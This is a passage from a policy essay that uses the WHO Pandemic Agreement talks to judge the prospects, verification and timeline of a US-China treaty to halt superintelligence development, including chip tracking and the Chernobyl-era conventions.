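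Anne-Claire Amprou, the French co-chair, emphasised mistrust. In Health Policy Watch's *Mistrust, Trump and Multilateralism*, she recalls that proposals sometimes aroused suspicion "not because of the content but because of the delegation" that made them. If she is right, a clear goal would help AI negotiators less than Manheim hopes, since the United States and China have many reasons to suspect each other's proposals.

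Manheim's nuclear example has a similar weakness. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all nuclear weapons under international control. The Soviet Union countered with a different method for reaching the same aim, and the two sides could not agree. Manheim himself says that it then took several decades to reach an agreement to stop the spread of the weapons, and that the world was lucky countries built them slowly in the meantime. He does not count on the same luck with AI, and thinks governments should have begun work on a framework treaty years ago. His own evidence therefore shows that states can share a goal and still go without a treaty for longer than they may have with AI.

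Leicht puts more weight on political incentives in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. After the First World War, the great powers were still in a costly naval arms race that reasonable argument had failed to stop. They agreed to limit their fleets in 1922, once Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships.

Manheim also says that the Pandemic Agreement contains no actual commitments, which is wrong if taken literally. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, and its parties would have to draw up prevention plans and set a policy on access conditions for publicly funded research. Nina Schwalbe, writing in the medical journal *BMJ* before the Assembly adopted the text, found "a range of new commitments" in it, though she added that they would need money and implementation. Wenham was much more critical, but the complaint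 was that the agreement offered "few concrete obligations" that would do much to reduce inequality in global health, not that it contained no commitments at all.

Manheim is close to right in practice. Most of the duties are heavily qualified, and a government that ignored them would face no penalty. In PBS's *Leaders worldwide struggle to draft pandemic treaty to avoid COVID mistakes*, one expert said of an earlier draft that WHO had no way to "make life really difficult" for such a government. Another, Adam Kamradt-Scott of Harvard, thought the treaty would at least create a forum where governments had to explain their actions.

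The largest exception is the share of vaccines, tests and drugs that manufacturers would owe under Article 12. Governments have spent well over a year fighting about the contracts behind that promise, which they would be unlikely to do if it bound no one. The dispute also fits poorly with Manheim's explanation. Both sides want countries to share viruses quickly and companies to make vaccines quickly, but they disagree about who owes what in return. States that agreed to halt superintelligence could similarly get stuck on who gives up most.

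### A treaty without Washington

When negotiators agreed on the text in April 2025, Tedros told them that "multilateralism is alive and well", according to Think Global Health's *Negotiators Finalize Terms for the Pandemic Agreement*. Schwalbe used the same words and added "with or without the US". An editorial in The National, *WHO's pandemic treaty is a shot in the arm for multilateralism* (2025), argued that the US exit complicated the response to the next pandemic but would not derail it.

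Amprou went further and said that the American withdrawal had galvanised the other states. In Cousin and Matute's account, Donald Trump's re-election at first demoralised the negotiators, and officials in many capitals wondered whether a treaty was still worth pursuing if WHO's largest funder was about to leave. Then the force of his attack on WHO "served as a jolt". Governments began to see the talks as a test of whether international cooperation could survive, and countries from several regions worked together to save them. Many of the hardest articles were still unresolved when the last session opened on 7 April 2025, but the negotiators had a complete text nine days later.

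These accounts come from people with a stake in the result. Amprou co-chaired the talks, Cousin ran a project to mediate between delegations, and Matute had negotiated for Chile. They may well be right about the mood, but a simpler explanation for the speed of the last nine days is that the negotiators put off the hardest question. The negotiators still had not settled it in September 2026, when an eighth round of talks on the annex ended with little progress and Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute told Lambert that the mood was "somber".

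The absence of the United States also makes the treaty worth less. Think Global Health noted that WHO had lost American money and the central role of the American drug industry, and that neither China nor any other power was likely to make up for the loss. IDDRI, a French policy institute, called the absence a significant weakness, but said it made the system even more necessary. The other states have adopted a text without the United States but have yet to show that they can bring a treaty into force without it.

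The closest argument to this in the AI debate is in a post by Franklin (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum, which does not mention the pandemic talks. Franklin argues that the rift between the United States and its allies gives "middle powers", such as Britain and the EU countries, more room to work with China on AI safety. They could impose safety rules on every AI company operating in their territory, and companies would comply to keep market access. James Love's plan for vaccine makers relies on the same kind of pressure. They could also set up joint procedures for responding to AI incidents. If China accepted some of these measures, Franklin thinks, Americans who favour caution would have a stronger case at home, and a US administration after 2028 might join.

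Franklin concedes that reckless development in the United States may be the more imminent danger. The pandemic case offers little help here. If the United States stays out of a pandemic treaty, the parties can still watch for outbreaks in their own countries, but a treaty to stop superintelligence that left out the United States would leave many of the leading developers free to continue. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, could not begin without the United States, because it would initially give the United States and China the two seats on an Executive Council that decides unanimously.

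### Evidence from many treaties

All three readings rest on one unfinished treaty and a few chosen comparisons. A 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues is broader. They gathered 224 studies that measured the effects of international treaties and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Poirier and Hoffman summarise the findings for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

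Of treaties in six policy areas, only those on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Some may have done harm. Studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with an increase in child labour, possibly because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them.

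Outside trade and finance, enforcement through measures such as financial penalties or expulsion was the only design feature associated with better treaty results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort. Their conclusion applies to the Pandemic Agreement, whose implementation mechanism must be "non-punitive".

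The review also found measurable effects from treaties negotiated in economic bodies, such as the World Trade Organization, but none from those negotiated through UN agencies, of which WHO is one. Larger forums tended to produce weaker treaties, perhaps because each additional country requires another concession. *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview about the review, suggests a threshold of about five countries. This is mildly encouraging for plans to start an AI treaty with two governments, but discouraging for plans to negotiate one in an assembly of more than 190.

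The review is weaker evidence about the nuclear treaties Manheim relies on. It covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the arms agreements between Washington and Moscow. It also depended on effects that researchers could measure, and it is hard to measure whether a treaty prevented a nuclear war. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may have shown no benefit because nobody had studied them rigorously enough.

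Treaties had larger effects when researchers measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty changes how governments behave, perhaps more than the later legal steps do. Governments have negotiated the Pandemic Agreement but cannot sign it until the annex is finished, so this finding makes the delay look more harmful.

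## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

### Do Washington and Beijing want to prevent the same thing?

David Manheim expects an AI treaty to avoid the fate of the pandemic talks because its goal is easy to state. That helps only if the United States and China share the goal. Their leaders' meetings in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen that November gave some evidence about whether they do.

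*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the September summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. In the Chinese account, Xi Jinping said the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi asked for closer coordination on safety risks so that AI "always remains under human control" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed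 to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Both governments say they want humans to stay in control, at least of weapons, but neither has offered to slow down. In the same interview, Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official who sees the danger that way will want to win the race and will regard a treaty that stops it as a concession.

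Trump's own remarks on regulating AI are mixed. In early November he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but then added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (as quoted in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026)).

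It is unclear whether Trump said "robust", as Business Standard has it, or "globalist", as in the Turkish news agency's report, Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). If he said "robust", he rejected strong rules of any kind, which is hard to reconcile with his remark about guardrails. If he said "globalist", he rejected international rules but left room for American ones, which is worse for a treaty. "Globalist" fits better with what his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written in September, that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

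The two governments also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. They use it for the whole technology, including products already on sale, while MIRI uses "superintelligence" for what it wants to prohibit. A ban would need a different term, because the governments already use this one for something they want more of.

Every government in the pandemic talks wanted fewer pandemics, but they still disagreed over priorities. The AI case looks similar so far. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their competition makes strong joint action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

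Governments may not need identical reasons to sign an AI treaty. MIRI hopes its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, will appeal to governments that worry about unemployment or terrorism but don't expect AI to escape control. Those worries could be enough to get them to sign. But Lennart Finke argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that governments would need to agree on the reason for a limit to judge when to lift it. A government worried about jobs and a government worried about extinction could sign the same halt and later disagree about whether it had achieved its purpose.

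The incident channel offers an early test of what the United States and China share. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments share an enemy if they use the channel only to warn each other about criminals and terrorists, but something closer to Manheim's goal if each promises to report when one of its own companies loses control of a model. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

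### Two governments or 194

WHO invited all its members to the pandemic talks because a new virus can emerge in any country. Companies in the United States and China do most of the work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, so MIRI's draft starts with those two governments and adds others later.

A treaty between two governments is much simpler to negotiate. They have one relationship to manage, while 194 governments have 18,721 pairs, though in practice blocs such as the Africa Group reduce the number. Two governments also don't have to satisfy other objectors, such as Slovakia. But a two-party treaty fails if either party stays out or leaves. The Pandemic Agreement needs 60 ratifications, so it could take effect with 134 WHO members outside it. When the United States walked out of the talks, the others adopted a text four months later. By contrast, the Anti-Ballistic Missile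 Treaty, which Washington and Moscow concluded in 1972, ended in June 2002, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal.

An AI treaty might have to allow an even quicker exit than the Pandemic Agreement, which requires a year's notice. Finke recommends four months for AI, based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips to match the leading members. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so members who had to wait longer than that to leave could fall behind. Finke also thinks that governments join more readily when they know they can leave.

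Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and a government that learned of the other's exit would have four months to respond. Each government would therefore be tempted to keep research teams together and chips in reserve from the first day, which would look to the other like preparation to cheat.

The treaty also cannot stay small. The United States and China could write the rules themselves, but nearly all governments would have to follow them. MIRI's draft estimates that an American pause would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. The time available to recruit other governments depends on how far behind the third country's developers are, which researchers can measure.

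An early forecast about the pandemic talks shows how much one can predict by looking only at the great powers. GZERO Media's *A GZERO pandemic*, published the week the Assembly launched the talks in 2021, predicted that the United States and China would both take part, since neither wanted to look like the obstacle, and that each would work to leave the treaty without "teeth". The US Senate, which has to approve treaties, dislikes giving up sovereignty. China would not give outsiders free access to outbreak sites, sensitive information or the people who had it.

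The treaty did end up without enforcement powers or inspections. But the text stayed weak after the United States left, so the United States can't have been the only government that wanted a weak treaty. The forecast also listed many European governments among the treaty's supporters, but the EU has since become a leading opponent of rigid duties on manufacturers, while China belongs to a bloc that wants mandatory benefit-sharing. In a negotiation among 194 states, the interests of middling powers mattered as much as the rivalry between the most powerful ones.

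The forecast may be more accurate for AI, because the two governments it concerned would at first be the only ones negotiating. Both obstacles it named would remain, and the Chinese one would be larger because a treaty to halt AI would consist largely of inspections, which the pandemic negotiators could leave out of theirs.

### Chips are easier to follow than viruses

Under the Pandemic Agreement, governments report on themselves and face no penalty for failing to comply. MIRI's draft treaty assumes that the parties distrust each other and centres on verification. Members would first locate existing AI chips, using company reports, intelligence, electricity records, inspections and whistleblowers. They would also track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about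 $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and small companies as well as the big laboratories.

At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might show whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one, which would allow fewer visits. The draft AI treaty's limit on training computation would constrain developers immediately, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much to train.

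AI differs most from pandemics in how easily access to a key input can be restricted, and this difference favours a treaty. A company that can't get a viral sequence from WHO's system may find it on another database. AI developers need thousands of physical chips, which can't be downloaded. The chips are expensive and specialised, and very few factories can make them.

The advantage does not extend to algorithms, which are as easy to copy as genetic sequences. Better algorithms let developers get the same ability from fewer chips, so MIRI's draft would also ban some research, relying on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. To enforce that ban, governments would have to track information that can travel by many routes, which is the problem James Love described for viruses.

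Chips may also become harder to track. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, so some of the controls a treaty would need exist, though they serve only the American side. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies were ordering few of the chips they could still buy under licence because China was building its own industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne). If that industry succeeds, other countries will not be able to count China's chips without its help.

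Finke considers two kinds of enforcement. In the hopeful kind, members jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any member can halt the rest by withholding its key. He bases his analysis on the pessimistic kind, in which no member can stop another and the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation. An AI treaty with the second kind of enforcement would have much firmer wording than the Pandemic Agreement but would not be much better enforced. Poirier and Hoffman's review found that oversight and transparency alone made no detectable difference to results, which gives little hope for such a treaty.

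Neither government has offered to hold a trial inspection, though both would learn more from one than from another draft treaty. Each could hide a forbidden training run in one of its large data centres, let the other's inspectors in, and see whether they found the run without learning the owner's secrets.

### What would other countries ask for?

The developing countries in the pandemic talks have some leverage because drug companies need their pathogen samples. Most states have nothing comparable to offer an AI developer. An AI treaty would need them to refuse to host unmonitored chips and to let inspectors in. A country that asks for payment not to build something it can't yet build has little leverage, though it gains more as chips spread. The Netherlands, which makes machines that the leading chip factories depend on, could ask for a lot from the start.

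Many countries would probably demand access to AI as a condition of joining, and MIRI expects something similar. In its draft, MIRI suggests offering security and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes, with sanctions for countries that still refuse. This bargain is easier than the one over vaccines in one respect, because access to an existing AI model could begin on the day a country joined. If the access stopped, the country could stop cooperating too. But a supplier can cut off a foreign customer within hours, and computing power is scarce, so poorer countries would have the same reason to want contracts as they did in Geneva.

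An exchange between the United States and China, the two leaders in AI, looks harder than the one in the pandemic talks, where each side had something the other could use. MIRI concedes that the United States would give up its technological lead. China would have to accept limits while it is still behind, and trust that they were not a way to keep it there. Neither country can offer the other anything equivalent in return.

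The WHO tobacco convention shows how long the detailed rules under a framework convention can take. Governments adopted the convention in May 2003, but its first protocol, on smuggling and other illicit trade, followed only in November 2012 and took effect in September 2018. The wait did limited harm because governments were already taxing cigarettes and banning advertisements under the main convention, but the Pandemic Agreement offers no similar benefit in the meantime.

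For an AI treaty, it therefore matters whether limits come first. Finke recommends an immediate, fixed-term limit on computing while a new organisation works out the conditions under which development could safely continue. This also postpones a hard question, but the limit applies in the meantime. If a convention instead began with principles and a secretariat and left limits and inspections for a later protocol, companies could keep training larger models until diplomats agreed on the limits.

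### The calendar

The Assembly launched the pandemic talks on 1 December 2021 and adopted the text on 20 May 2025, 41 months later. The annex is due in May 2027, month 65. An earlier finish was possible in principle, but Buder reported that people close to the talks thought it unlikely. The tobacco convention then needed another 21 months, from 21 May 2003 to 27 February 2005, to enter into force. If AI talks began in January 2027 and went at the same speed, they would reach each stage on these dates:

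| Stage | Months from launch | AI talks starting January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Main text adopted | 41 | June 2030 |
| Annex finished, at the earliest | 65 | June 2032 |
| Treaty in force | 86 | March 2034 |

MIRI's draft, from November 2025, cites independent experts who think AI is as likely as not to have automated AI research by dates ranging from 2028 to 2033, depending on the expert. Once AI research is automated, according to the draft, AI might far surpass people within months or a few years. If an AI treaty followed the Pandemic Agreement's timetable, governments would adopt a text two years after the earliest of these dates and be bound by it only after the last. At twice that pace, the treaty would enter into force in August 2030. To have it in force by January 2028, governments would have to move about seven times as fast as the pandemic timetable.

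Two governments that already had a draft ought to move faster than the WHO's members did, and they would not need to wait for dozens of ratifications. But governments must first decide to negotiate. For pandemics, that decision came more than eight months after leaders called for a treaty, and for AI it has not been made.

Delay would also damage an AI treaty in a different way. In September 2026, nearly five years into the pandemic talks, a few delegations still saw no reason to rush, according to Ramakrishnan. They may be right, since a better annex next year could still be useful in the next pandemic. An AI treaty, by contrast, would become harder to verify as chips spread and more countries learned to make them, and it would be of little use once somebody had built what it was meant to prevent.

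Governments can move much faster than they did on the Pandemic Agreement. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August to draft two conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping them respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency's member states adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October 1986, and the assistance convention on 26 February 1987.

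The two 1986 conventions on nuclear accidents were negotiated quickly because they required little of governments. A government had to warn its neighbours about an accident that sent radiation across borders, and could ask for help or offer it. It did not have to close a reactor, change a design or admit an inspector, and the duty to notify did not cover nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so the experts had a text to work from. The Soviet Union had kept quiet about the Chernobyl accident until Swedish instruments detected the fallout. It wanted to repair its reputation, and Mikhail Gorbachev called for a warning system in May. The notification convention needed only three ratifications to enter into force.

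An agreement to report AI accidents could follow this model, and the US–China incident channel is a first step towards one. If talks began in January 2027 and moved as fast as those after Chernobyl, the agreement would be in force by July. But the Chernobyl negotiators were responding to an accident that had frightened all of Europe. An agreement on reporting would also leave AI companies free to train whatever they liked. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of the reactors themselves, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until June 1994, and it came into force in October 1996. Its parties review one another's reports, and it sets no penalties.
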